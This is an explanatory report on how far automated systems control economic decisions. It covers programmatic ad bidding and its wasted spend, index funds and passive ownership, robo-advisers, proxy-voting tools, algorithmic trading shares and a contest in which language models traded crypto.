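Advertisers used to set bids themselves, often one for each group of search keywords. In most newer systems, they state a goal, such as getting the most sales within a daily budget, and may add a condition, such as at least $4 of sales per dollar spent. The system then uses these to set bids.

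Google's Performance Max, which opened to all advertisers in 2021, also decides where the ads appear. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, and some text and pictures. Google's software then divides the money among search results, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other sites, and combines the text and pictures into ads. The advertiser can suggest who its likely customers are, but the software can show the ads to other people too. For several years, advertisers could not easily see how much they spent on each channel. Google began adding reports that show this in 2025.

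Meta's Advantage+ does much the same on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that a business should eventually need only to state an objective and connect a bank account, without supplying pictures, choosing a target audience or measuring results. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to automate whole campaigns by the end of 2026. Part of the plan was already in wide use. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that spending through Meta's end-to-end automated tools had passed an annual rate of $60 billion, roughly 30% of Meta's advertising revenue for the year. Meta calls these tools end-to-end, but many of the advertisers using them still supplied their own pictures.

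Marketers still intervene in automated campaigns. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries by DoubleVerify, a company that sells bidding software. The share using AI bidding tools from outside the ad platforms rose from 42% to 50% in a year, but the time they spent adjusting campaigns by hand fell by only 14 minutes a week. Some of that time may be spent checking what the software did.

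### How much money is involved

The most detailed count comes from IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which the accounting firm PwC compiles for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body. It divides US internet advertising in 2025 as follows:

- $162.4 billion was programmatic, meaning that machines handled the buying and selling;
- $114.2 billion was for search advertising, which the report counts separately;
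- $18.0 billion was for everything else.

Programmatic spending was therefore $162.4 billion, which is 55% of the $294.6 billion total, or 90% if search is left out. Neither percentage measures how much of the spending software decided. IAB's definition covers self-service platforms and ad networks as well as open auctions. It also includes "automated guaranteed" deals, in which the buyer and seller fix the price and volume and software only delivers the ads. The programmatic figure excludes search, but search engines also sell ads by automated auction, and bidding software makes many of those purchases. The amount spent on ad slots that software chose individually could therefore be well above or below $162.4 billion.

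WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) put global advertising revenue at $1.3 trillion for the year, excluding US political ads, but did not count programmatic buying separately. WPP Media, which buys advertising for large companies, has since raised its growth forecast from 8.9% to 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026).

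GroupM, as the company was then called, estimated that 69.5% of advertising revenue was already "AI-enabled" and that the share would pass 90% by 2029 (Axios, 2024). This figure comes close to measuring whether AI had any part in the process. An earlier GroupM definition, quoted in MediaPost's *GroupM Benchmarks AI-Enabled Ad Spending At $370B, Projects $1.3T By 2032*, covered uses from "insight generation to activation and optimization". Under that definition, a campaign could qualify because a machine-learning tool helped analyse its audience, even if people chose every placement.

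Company accounts give reliable totals for advertising revenue but don't separate automated buying decisions from human ones. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $295 billion of advertising revenue for 2025, and Meta reported about $196 billion. Nearly all of Meta's ads go through its own auction, so its advertising revenue is a fair upper limit on the spending its software allocates. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together took 57.6% of advertising revenue outside China, up from 43.8% five years earlier, according to Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026).

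### What happens to a dollar

The advertisers' association (ANA) has tried to trace advertisers' spending through the open market, which covers websites, mobile apps and internet television but not search or social media. It counts an impression as good if a measurement company could check it, it was viewable on screen, no bot was involved, and it did not appear on a "made-for-advertising" site. Such sites exist mainly to carry ads and usually fill their pages with cheap material. The table compares the association's 2023 study with its results for the second quarter of 2026, published in August (ANA, 2026).

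| Share of each dollar | 2023 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to buying and selling platforms | 29% | 27.2% |
| Lost on impressions that failed the test | 35% | 27.7% |
| Spent on good impressions | 36% | 45.1% |

More than half of the money still does not buy what advertisers want. Not all of this money is wasted, because the platforms do work for their fees and people may have seen many of the impressions that nobody could measure. But an impression that passes the test may still go unnoticed, and the figures leave out what advertisers pay their agencies.

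The improvement is also uncertain, partly because the mix of advertisers has changed. The 2023 study covered 21 marketers, whereas 66 contributed data in the first quarter of 2026. The share fell to 36.3% at the end of 2025 before it recovered. The association called 45.1% a record, but ANA (2025) had reported that 47.1% of spending reached publishers in the third quarter of 2025, so the two figures probably measure different things. ANA (2025) based its widely quoted estimate of a $26.8 billion annual loss worldwide on one quarter of data from 21 marketers, covering $146 million of spending.

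Spending on made-for-advertising sites fell sharply once advertisers knew about it. These sites received about 15% of spending in the association's first count, in 2023. Their share stayed between 0.4% and 0.6% during 2025, then rose to 1.1% in early 2026. Bidding software had bought ad slots on these sites for years because the slots were cheap and scored well on the measures it used, such as whether an ad was on the screen. People had to notice the problem and exclude the sites.

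In 2021, a US jury convicted Aleksandr Zhukov of running a fraud scheme that used about 1,900 rented servers to imitate people browsing counterfeit websites. Advertisers' software paid more than $7 million for ads that no human saw. The association now puts invalid traffic at 0.1% of spending, but it can count only the bots that filters catch, and its figures include the rest as valid impressions.

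The gap between advertisers suggests how much supervision matters. In the second quarter of 2026, the better-performing half spent 52.3% of their money on good impressions, compared with 31.1% for the other half. Some gap is inevitable because the association sorts advertisers by this result. But the better half also bought from about 19,000 fewer sites and apps, which an advertiser can choose to do. Kimberly-Clark, which makes tissues and nappies, cut its cost per good impression by 31.4% after examining records of its individual purchases.

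Price is a poor guide to quality. In the first quarter, the better half of buyers paid $5.45 per thousand impressions while the others paid $7.40, and the association concluded that quality reduces cost. In the next quarter, the better half paid more, $7.90 against $6.55, but still paid less for each good impression.

### Whose interests the bidding serves

A large platform may write the bidding software, run the auction, sell the space and report the results. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) notes that advertisers judge only their cumulative results, while the platform has access to all the data. In a survey for McKinsey's *The agentic advertising economy*, 42% of advertisers named reliance on "black box optimization" as a key risk.

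The conflict can arise from the objective alone. A program set to maximize sales from a budget, with no minimum return, will try to spend the whole budget. If competition is weak, λ can fall below 1, and at 0.8 the program pays up to $1.25 for a dollar of expected sales. The platform collects the full budget, while the advertiser loses money on its last purchases. A minimum return prevents this if the advertiser knows what minimum to set.

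The platform could also profit from what advertisers tell it. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) gives an example with two buyers. One values all the available space at $10 but has only $6, and the other values it at $4 and has $4. With one price for everyone, the seller can earn at most $6. If it prices the space at each buyer's own valuation, it can sell 60% to the first for $6 and the rest to the second for $1.60, for a total of $7.60. The paper does not claim that any platform does this, and notes that such pricing could be illegal. It also cites a proof that neither first-price nor second-price auctions always reward advertisers for telling an automated bidder their true goals. An advertiser might do better by understating what it is willing to pay.

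US courts have found that Google used its position against its customers. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had a monopoly in search text advertising and had raised prices partly by adjusting its auctions. In April 2025, another judge ruled that it had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software publishers use to sell ad space, though she rejected a claim about advertisers' buying tools. These rulings concern the auctions more than the automated bids, but Google's bidding software cannot fully protect advertisers in auctions that Google itself adjusts.

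Experiments have mostly tested whether ads work, and the value of a bidding program depends on whether the result it counts reflects that. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes tests at eBay. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, almost all of those visitors arrived through the free results instead. People searching for eBay are likely to buy something there, so a program that maximised recorded sales would have bought these ads and credited them with sales that would mostly have happened anyway.

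In another experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant for men and women equally. The ad-buying software showed it to more men, because other advertisers bid more for young women's attention and the software favored viewers who cost less to reach.

To test platform bidding directly, an advertiser would randomly assign regions to use the platform's bidding, an independent bidder or no ads, then compare total sales from its own records. Aggarwal and colleagues, who work at Google, say that automated bidding improves performance. It probably does for many advertisers, since few could adjust thousands of bids by hand. But even if automated bidding outperforms manual bidding, the platform could still keep much of the gain.

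### Who controls the budget

The five control questions have different answers for a campaign on the open market and one in which the platform handles almost everything.

| | Open-market campaign | Performance Max or Advantage+ |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | The advertiser or its agency | The advertiser, from the platform's list of goals |
| Selects each transaction | The demand-side platform's software, within chosen audiences and sites | The platform's software, which also chooses most of the audience and placements |
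| Approves it | Nobody | Nobody |
| Can stop or reverse it | The advertiser can pause at any time; it may recover money for detected fraud | The advertiser can pause at any time; refunds depend on the platform |
| Receives the proceeds | Publishers, after fees; the advertiser gets any extra sales | The platform, which shares some with other sites; the advertiser gets any extra sales |

This can reasonably be called benign delegation because the budget caps the loss, a person can stop the campaign within minutes, and the software keeps none of the money. Advertisers have also kept choosing it. WPP Media reports that advertising has reached its highest share of world GDP since at least 1999 and attributes this to measurable results.

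Professionals with large budgets took years to discover that their software was buying space on worthless sites, and they found out only after some of them obtained the detailed records. By then, the industry had grown around the automated system. An advertiser can still leave Google or Meta, but three companies hold so much of the market that the advertiser may have few other ways to reach the same customers. Advertisers gave up control to companies that both own the software and sell the space.

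A large advertiser can check the platform's report by switching off its ads in a few randomly chosen regions and watching its sales. A small shop with a $20 daily budget makes too few sales for such a test to detect anything, so it has to rely on the report.

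## Capital managed by index funds, quantitative funds and robo-advisers

US index funds held $21.88 trillion in June 2026, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). People write the lists and rules that these funds follow. Funds that describe themselves as run by AI are thousands of times smaller.

### How an index fund decides what to hold

An index provider, such as S&P Dow Jones Indices or FTSE Russell, publishes a list of securities and a weight for each. A fund company licenses the index and buys everything on the list, or a representative sample. Most large share indexes weight companies by market value, usually counting only the shares that the public can trade, so a company that makes up 6% of the index's value gets 6% of the fund's money.

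Price changes alone do not require an index fund to trade. Suppose a $10 billion fund tracks an index of three companies, A, B and C, worth $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion. It holds $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion of their shares. If A's share price rises by 10%, the fund's holding in A grows to $6.6 billion and still matches A's new weight in the index.

The fund has to trade when the list changes. Suppose the provider now replaces C with D, a company worth $140 billion.

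| Company | Market value | Fund's holding before | Fund's holding after | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $660 billion | $6.60 billion | $6.36 billion | Sells $0.24 billion |
| B | $300 billion | $3.00 billion | $2.89 billion | Sells $0.11 billion |
| C | $100 billion | $1.00 billion | None | Sells $1.00 billion |
| D | $140 billion | None | $1.35 billion | Buys $1.35 billion |

Nobody at the fund judges whether D is a good business. Staff decide how to carry out the trades, but they have little freedom over timing, because buying at a price other than the one the index uses would make the fund's return differ from the index's. If index funds together owned a fifth of every company in this index, they would need to buy almost a fifth of D's shares, mostly on one day. Family Wealth Report describes a complaint that this crowding moves prices against the funds, a cost that does not appear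 in their published expense ratios.

Some index providers leave more to human judgment than others. FTSE Russell ranks US companies by size and applies published rules fairly mechanically. At S&P Dow Jones Indices, a committee chooses the members of the S&P 500 from the companies that meet its criteria. Tesla met the profit requirement in the summer of 2020, but the committee passed it over in September and added it only in December. Funds tracking the index then had to buy tens of billions of dollars of its shares. *The Active Side of Indexing*, by Robert Arnott and a co-author for the CFA Institute Research Foundation, questions whether funds weighted by market value are passive at all.

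### How much money follows an index

In June 2026, index funds held 53.7% of the money in US long-term funds, which exclude money market funds, and 63.8% of the money in funds that invest mainly in US shares. Morningstar, a fund research company, put the passive share of US fund assets at over 55% at the end of 2025, up from 53% a year earlier.

Growth in these assets partly reflects share prices. Investors added $119 billion to index funds in June 2026, but the funds' assets rose by only $59 billion, so falling prices must have reduced them by about $60 billion. When prices rise, assets can grow even if investors add no money.

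The Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* reports that index funds specialising in US shares held 19% of the US stock market at the end of 2025, up from 11% in 2015. Actively managed funds held another 11%. Pension funds, hedge funds, individuals and others held the remaining 70% or so, and some of them also follow an index.

Chinco and Sammon (2024), in *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is*, estimated this hidden indexing from trading on the days when an index changes. Everyone who tracks the index has to buy a new member at about the same time, so

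assets tracking the index × the company's weight = shares traded × price.

Suppose a company joins an index with a weight of 0.1%, and $2 billion more of its shares than usual change hands that day. The money tracking the index must then be $2 billion divided by 0.001, or $2 trillion. If declared index funds account for only $1 trillion, other investors must account for the remaining $1 trillion.

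By this method, passive investors owned 33.5% of the US stock market in 2021, while index funds owned 16%. Chinco and Sammon attribute the difference to institutions that run their own index portfolios and to "closet indexers", who present themselves as stock pickers but hold portfolios close to the index. *The Rise of Passive Investing* (Huebner, 2024) gives a real example of the trading spike from June 2021, when the cooler maker YETI moved from the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, to the Russell 1000, an index of larger ones.

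The method can overcount because shares may change hands several times in a day, as Loualiche (2023) notes in *The Passive-Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is*, a set of conference comments on an earlier version of the paper. If a trader buys $1 billion of shares in the morning and sells them to index funds at the close, volume is $2 billion but the funds have bought only $1 billion. Loualiche also notes that closet indexers may behave differently on ordinary days. The 33.5% figure is therefore better read as the share of the market that trades like an index fund when an index changes than as the share that never exercises judgment.

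Index providers publish even larger totals. S&P Dow Jones Indices counted $19.8 trillion indexed to its benchmarks in its 2025 survey, but $5.2 trillion of that was the face value of exchange-traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on an index. It counted another $12.1 trillion as "benchmarked", meaning that managers compare their results with an index but can choose their own holdings. This second figure does not belong in a total for rule-based management.

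### What passive ownership does to prices

An index fund does not sell a share just because it has become expensive. Economists measure investors' sensitivity to price by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which an investor cuts a holding when the price rises by 1%. An index fund's elasticity is close to zero. Growth in indexing would therefore make each large order move prices further if other investors did not respond to that growth.

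Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, estimated how much the others do respond. In their model, an active investor trades more aggressively when the rest of the market is less sensitive to prices. A simplified version treats all active investors as alike. They hold a fraction *a* of the market, and each has the elasticity *b* − χ*E*, where *E* is the elasticity of the whole market and χ is the strength of the response. Since passive investors contribute nothing,

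*E* = *a*(*b* − χ*E*), which gives *E* = *ab*/(1 + χ*a*).

A small percentage fall in *a* therefore reduces *E* by that percentage multiplied by 1/(1 + χ*a*). Haddad and colleagues estimate χ at about 3. If active investors hold two thirds of the market, the multiplier is one third, matching the 0.33 they report. Active investing fell by 32% over about 20 years, so demand for individual stocks became about 11% less elastic. Active investors offset roughly two thirds of the direct effect.

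The 32% fall roughly matches Bank of America figures quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *As Passive Investing Spreads, Overall Market Becomes Less Competitive*, which show active investors' share dropping from 78% in 2000 to 55% in 2019, a fall of nearly 30%.

*How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (Chaudhry, 2026) summarises a common finding in this literature that buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by about 2%. If demand became 11% less elastic, the same purchase would raise the price by about 2.25%.

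Critics think economists are mismeasuring elasticity, which is how strongly investors' demand responds to price. *Demand-System Asset Pricing* (Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann, 2025) argues that measured elasticity can be near one when the true figure is almost infinite. If Microsoft's share price rises for reasons unrelated to its business, for example, investors would like to switch to Apple, a close substitute. But if many of them try, Apple's price rises too and the reason to switch disappears. Investors then seem not to care about Microsoft's price, although they would have switched quickly if Apple's price had stayed the same.

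Van Binsbergen, David and Opp object on different grounds in a 2026 paper that Chaudhry discusses. They argue that existing studies understate investors' sensitivity to price by orders of magnitude because they mostly observe long-lasting price changes. A share that is 1% too cheap offers a quick profit if it will recover tomorrow, but not if it will stay cheap for years. Chaudhry replies that shoppers likewise stockpile cereal during a one-day discount but barely react to a permanent one. In Chaudhry's view, neither response is the "true" one, and which to measure depends on the question being studied.

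Chaudhry's reply is persuasive for index funds, since the move into them has lasted decades and shows no sign of reversing, but it does not answer Fuchs and colleagues. The error they describe depends on how quickly other share prices respond. Indexing could change that speed, so the error may not scale every estimate by the same factor, and the 11% could be wrong. Haddad, He and colleagues concede in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing* (2025) that standard regressions identify only the relative elasticity between similar assets, and that estimating the elasticity of the whole market requires other evidence. The 11% is best treated as a rough estimate from one kind of model.

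Other researchers doubt that passive ownership makes markets less efficient. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024) summarises the argument that prices depend on who trades and that index funds trade little for their size. Quantitative funds trade much more, but they may not restore the lost sensitivity to price. *The Elasticity of Quantitative Investment* (2023) finds that the quantitative investors it models are also inelastic and should have little effect on the market's elasticity.

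### Written rules and machine judgment

Quantitative funds use programs to choose holdings, usually without following a public index. A simple one might buy the 10% of US companies with the lowest share prices relative to profits each month. People chose the measure and the cut-off, so the software only applies their rule, and the fund works much like an index fund with a private list. In a machine-learning fund, the software makes choices that no person has already made. It estimates from past data which signals predict returns, and the staff may not know what the fund will buy until the software produces an order.

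Fund statistics rarely make this distinction. FactSet's *ETF Investors Identity Crisis* (2026) sorts exchange-traded funds (ETFs) into three rule-based types and an active type "in which humans select and weigh the portfolio securities". An ETF in which a model picks the securities fits none of these four types well.

Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists the gross assets of each private fund but does not record whether a person or a program picks the holdings. The data firm HFR estimated that the entire hedge fund industry managed about $5 trillion in late 2025, so quantitative hedge funds managed at most that much. That figure does not include quantitative mutual funds.

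Bridgewater, a large US hedge fund firm, shows why a better total is hard to calculate. HedgeFundsList's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP* says the firm reported $150.2 billion of regulatory assets, a measure that does not deduct borrowing. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* describes fifty years of "systematic" research, so a broad definition could count the whole firm as quantitative, even though people devised most of its systems.

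Bridgewater's AIA Labs strategy is much closer to machine judgment. Fortune (2024) reported the launch of a $2 billion fund that uses machine learning to make its decisions. According to *Bridgewater*, a HedgeCo.Net article from March 2026, the strategy had reportedly passed $5 billion. The Form ADV data from the same month show $3.3 billion of gross assets in one AIA fund, and the strategy could also run through other funds and accounts, which could explain the difference. Even $5 billion is less than 0.025% of what US index funds hold. Bridgewater says that experienced investors give the system feedback, and that the firm eventually wants AI to transform Pure Alpha, its main fund.

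The AI fund returned 11.9% in 2025, while Pure Alpha gained 33% and the S&P 500 just under 17%, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha outpaces peers with 33% 2025 gain*. One year is too short to separate skill from luck, and a fair comparison has to adjust for risk, because a fund that borrows to double its positions roughly doubles its gains and losses. The result therefore does not prove that the people were better investors, but it also does not support the idea that AI funds will attract capital simply by outperforming everyone else.

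AI-managed ETFs have been available to ordinary investors for longer. The best known, AIEQ, opened in 2017 using IBM's Watson software. It held only around $100 million in 2025 and had trailed the S&P 500 since its launch. *Do AI-powered mutual funds perform better?* (Chen and Ren, 2022) found that a small group of AI-run funds beat comparable funds with human managers but did not beat the market.

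Human fund managers are not hard to beat. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) found that only 25% of active funds survived and beat their passive peers over the ten years to June 2026. The share was 13% for funds that buy large US companies and 45% for bond funds, so the case for indexing is weaker in bonds. Investors in US shares who want to stop relying on a human stock picker can already use index funds, which are cheap and need no AI.

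### How a robo-adviser manages an account

A robo-adviser is an online service that builds and maintains a portfolio for a client, usually from index ETFs. For example, a 35-year-old might open an account with $10,000 for her retirement.

1. She answers a questionnaire about her income, her goal, when she will need the money, and what she would do if her investments fell by a fifth.
2. The software turns her answers into a risk score, say 7 out of 10.
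3. The score maps to a model portfolio that the firm's staff designed, here 70% shares and 30% bonds. The software buys $7,000 of share funds and $3,000 of bond funds.
4. Over the next year, the shares gain 20% and the bonds stay flat. Shares are now $8,400 of $11,400, or 73.7%. If the firm allows a drift of three percentage points, the software sells $420 of shares and buys bonds to return to 70%.
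5. In a taxable account, it also looks for losses. If a fund that cost $2,000 falls to $1,500, the software sells it, buys a similar fund and records a $500 loss to set against taxable gains.

At a 15% tax rate, that loss saves her $75 now. Some of this saving only delays tax, because the replacement fund cost $1,500 and a later sale will produce a larger taxable gain. US law also disallows the loss if she buys a nearly identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Tax lawyers call this a "wash sale", which is different from wash trading. In 2018, the SEC found that Wealthfront, a large robo-adviser, had falsely told clients it watched for wash sales. The SEC found that wash sales had occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using Wealthfront's tax-loss service.

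All five steps can run on fixed rules. The client gives up control over individual trades, but the third step, in which the provider chooses the portfolios, matters more. In 2022, Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over its robo-adviser. The SEC said Schwab had not disclosed that, by its own analysis, the cash held in clients' portfolios would reduce their returns in most market conditions. Schwab's bank earned interest by lending out that cash.

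Robo-advisers manage far less money than index funds. Wealthfront reported about $88 billion in mid-2025, roughly half of it in cash accounts, and Betterment had more than $60 billion. Adding these sums to index fund assets would count much of the money twice, because robo-advisers invest client money in index funds, whose totals already include it.

Betterment and Vanguard still offer human advisers to clients with larger balances. Goldman Sachs sold its automated investment accounts to Betterment in 2024, and JPMorgan closed its automated service the same year. Clients may accept software for routine trades but want to talk to a person after a market crash or a divorce.

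The five control questions have these answers for a robo-advised account and a fund run by machine learning.

| | Robo-advised account | Fund run by machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | The client, through the questionnaire; the provider, by designing the portfolios | The fund's managers; investors choose whether to join |
| Selects each transaction | The provider's rules | The model, within limits that staff set |
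| Approves it | Nobody | Usually nobody, though staff supervise risk and trading |
| Can stop or reverse it | The client can leave at any time but may owe tax | Managers can halt the model; investors can withdraw on the dates the fund allows |
| Receives the proceeds | The client, less fees and any interest the provider keeps on cash | Investors, less fees that often include a share of profits |

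### Who votes the shares

Shares also carry votes on directors, executive pay and mergers. The investors in an index fund bear the gains and losses, but the fund's manager normally casts the votes. Index funds have given a few managers control of many of the scattered votes that Berle and Means described.

The five largest US fund firms managed 58% of mutual fund and ETF assets at the end of 2025, up from 35% in 2005, according to the Investment Company Institute. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) found that the three largest index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, held an average of about 20% of each S&P 500 company in 2017 and cast about 25% of the votes, because many other shareholders did not vote. Bebchuk and Hirst expected their share of votes to reach about 40% within two decades. Index funds' share of the US market has since grown from 13% to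 19%, so the three managers' share of votes has probably risen too.

So far, these votes have mostly supported company management. In the year to June 2025, US investment companies backed 92% of management proposals and 25% of shareholder proposals. Most management proposals were routine, such as uncontested director elections. Support for shareholder proposals ranged from 15% on social and environmental matters to 48% on shareholder rights and takeover defences.

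Some managers now let investors choose how to vote. BlackRock began offering this to institutions in 2022, and by the end of 2023 clients with about $600 billion of the $2.6 trillion in eligible assets had taken it up. Vanguard reported in 2025 that fewer than 100,000 of the millions of eligible investors in its programme had picked a policy. Investors mostly choose from a short list of policies, some written by proxy advisers, the firms that research company votes and recommend how to cast them. Choosing a policy gives an investor more say over the objective but leaves the individual votes to whoever applies the policy.

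The volume of votes explains the demand for such help. Shareholders of the 3,000 largest US public companies considered 26,106 proposals that year. One person spending ten minutes on each would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all. Most meetings also fall within a few months in spring. Two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the market, and critics have long complained that fund managers follow them too closely. Glass Lewis said in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a standard set of recommendations from 2027.

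In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would stop using proxy advisers for US votes and rely on Proxy IQ, an AI tool it had built. The tool would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers, who would still make the final decisions. In Fama and Jensen's terms, software takes over initiation and the managers keep ratification, though few managers would have a reason to study an uncontested election.

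Moving the work in-house lets JPMorgan correct the tool's policy itself. Managers with their own tools might also vote less alike than clients of the same two advisers did, though that difference could disappear if the tools use similar language models. Companies may also learn to write their shareholder documents to suit the software that reads them. US funds must publish how they voted, but not how often their staff overruled a recommendation. Publishing that number for contested mergers and board elections would help show whether the portfolio managers were still making the decisions.

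## Trading decided by algorithms

Algorithmic trading is any trading in which a program decides whether, when, at what price or in what quantity to place an order. It makes up much of the trading on large exchanges, but a person has often already decided what to buy or sell. A fast trading program can account for far more trading than an index fund with far less capital, because it may hold a share for only a few seconds while the fund may hold one for decades.

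### One order and three programs

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to sell 100,000 shares of a company. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so she gives the order to an execution algorithm and sets it to account for 10% of trading volume. If 20,000 shares trade each minute, the program sells 2,000 and finishes in 50 minutes. It chooses the time, size and price of each small sale. A draft European standard for trading firms, *RTS 6* (2015), describes such programs as acting "once the investment decision has been taken".

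One of the buyers is a high-frequency market maker, a firm whose program constantly offers to buy and sell. The program bids $49.99, asks $50.01, and buys 200 of the fund's shares at $49.99. Holding them is risky, so it lowers both prices by a cent to attract buyers. A few seconds later it sells the shares at $50.00 and makes $2. The firm's staff chose which shares to trade and how many the program may hold, but the program chose both trades.

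Another buyer is a fund that lets a model choose its positions. The model predicts that the price will rise by 0.3% by tomorrow. Trading costs 0.1%, so the model buys 10,000 shares for $500,000 and expects to make $1,000. Nobody at the fund chose this company. The model may send the order to a separate execution algorithm, which decides how to buy the shares.

### How much trading is automated

Official figures use different definitions, and several are old. For futures, *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2019), by Haynes and Roberts of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, uses records from the US exchange operator CME that mark each electronic order as manual or automated. For shares, *HFT activity in EU equity markets* (2014), by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, covers 100 companies from nine countries. For currencies, *The FX trade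 execution landscape* (2025), by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, draws on the bank's own survey.

| Market | Share | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US currency futures | 84.4% of volume | Automated orders | November 2016 to October 2018 |
| US share-index futures | 73.7% of volume | Automated orders | Same |
| US interest-rate futures | 71.2% of volume | Automated orders | Same |
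| US farm-product futures | 55.5% of volume | Automated orders | Same |
| EU shares | 24% of value | Trading by specialist high-frequency firms | May 2013 |
| EU shares | 43% of value | Trading by any firm that changes or cancels orders very quickly | May 2013 |
| Currencies worldwide | 59% of turnover | Electronic trading, including by people | April 2025 |

The two figures for EU shares cover the same market and month. The lower one excludes the fast trading desks of investment banks, but the higher one can include banks' execution algorithms. In the United States, the SEC noted in 2010 that high-frequency trading was typically estimated at half of share volume or more.

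The currency figure is only a rough upper limit for algorithmic trading because it also includes trades people make by clicking on a price. A BIS committee estimated in 2020 that execution algorithms handled 10–20% of spot currency trading, the exchange of currencies for almost immediate delivery. That estimate excludes dealers' own pricing programs.

For crypto, even the total trading volume is unreliable. Cong and colleagues estimated in *Crypto Wash Trading* that fake trades averaged more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. On many decentralised exchanges, a program is on one side of every trade, though the customer on the other side may well be a person. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes how these "automated market makers" replaced dealers with a pool of assets and a formula that sets the price. A common formula keeps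 the product of the two amounts in the pool constant. If a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, the product is 1,000,000. Someone who buys one token must pay about $101, which leaves 99 tokens and $10,101 in the pool and keeps the product at about 1,000,000.

The measured share of automated trading also depends on whether a statistic counts orders or trades. Suppose programs place 70% of orders by volume, and orders are matched at random. Programs would be on both sides of 49% of trades, on one side of 42%, and on neither side of 9%. The same market could then be reported as 49% automated (counting trades with programs on both sides), 70% (counting orders) or 91% (counting trades with a program on at least one side).

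### Why large volume needs little capital

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every account that traded the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, over four days in May 2010. On the first three days, about 15 high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of volume, or roughly 820,000 contracts a day. Their combined net holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. At $50,000 a contract, they traded about $41 billion a day with a net holding of at most about $200 million.

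Figures for the wider futures market show the same pattern. Haynes and Roberts found that automated traders in many products typically closed a position well within a day, and often within a minute. A high share of volume gives these firms influence over the prices other people pay, but it gives them very little of the underlying wealth.

### The European record of who decided

European law already requires investment firms to report whether a person or an algorithm made a trading decision. Under the regulation RTS 22 (European Commission, 2017), firms send transaction reports to their national regulators. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for executing the trade. Regulators want this information because whoever made the decision may be responsible for market abuse.

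KodiHQ's *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements* sets out the four ways that firms trading their own money can combine the fields.

| Investment decision | Execution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A trader picks a share and types in the order |
| Person | Algorithm | A trader picks a share and a program splits up the order |
| Algorithm | Person | A model picks a share and a trader telephones a broker |
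| Algorithm | Algorithm | A model picks a share and a program buys it |

A regulator could publish the value of trading in each row every quarter. Growth in the second row would mean that programs were carrying out more of people's decisions, while growth in the last two would mean that programs were making more of the decisions themselves. ESMA (2026) used transaction reports to show how share trading changed between 2022 and 2025. It found, for example, that trading through exchanges' order books stayed at around 75–80% of volume. The same reports could be used to track whether people or programs made the trading decisions.

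Such a series would miss many decisions by funds, because Field 57 covers only decisions made inside the reporting firm. If a hedge fund's model orders 10,000 shares through a broker, the broker's report shows that a client decided, but not that the client used a model. Field 59 has a similar gap, because the broker enters the code "NORE" if the client also dictated how to trade, according to ESMA guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Block 5* (2016).

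Firms also have some discretion over which person or algorithm to name. According to Finance Magnates, when both a person and an algorithm contribute to execution, the firm must decide which is primarily responsible and report that one. A blog post on Finextra predicted that the reports would be full of algorithms, because most traders use some automated help, such as an order that triggers when a share falls to a set price. Finextra's *Do you invest or do you execute* adds that a market maker's program does not clearly make "investment" decisions, since its owner would rather hold no position.

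An algorithm's identifier does not show whether the algorithm follows a fixed rule or learned its behaviour from data. Firms could report this without much extra work. They already have to approve, timestamp and record every material change to their algorithms, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

### Language models trading real money

In October 2025, the AI company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade crypto in a public contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1 wanted to know whether a model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance", according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models received the same prompts and traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and let traders borrow to enlarge their bets. The contest ended on 3 November, after just over two weeks.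 ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

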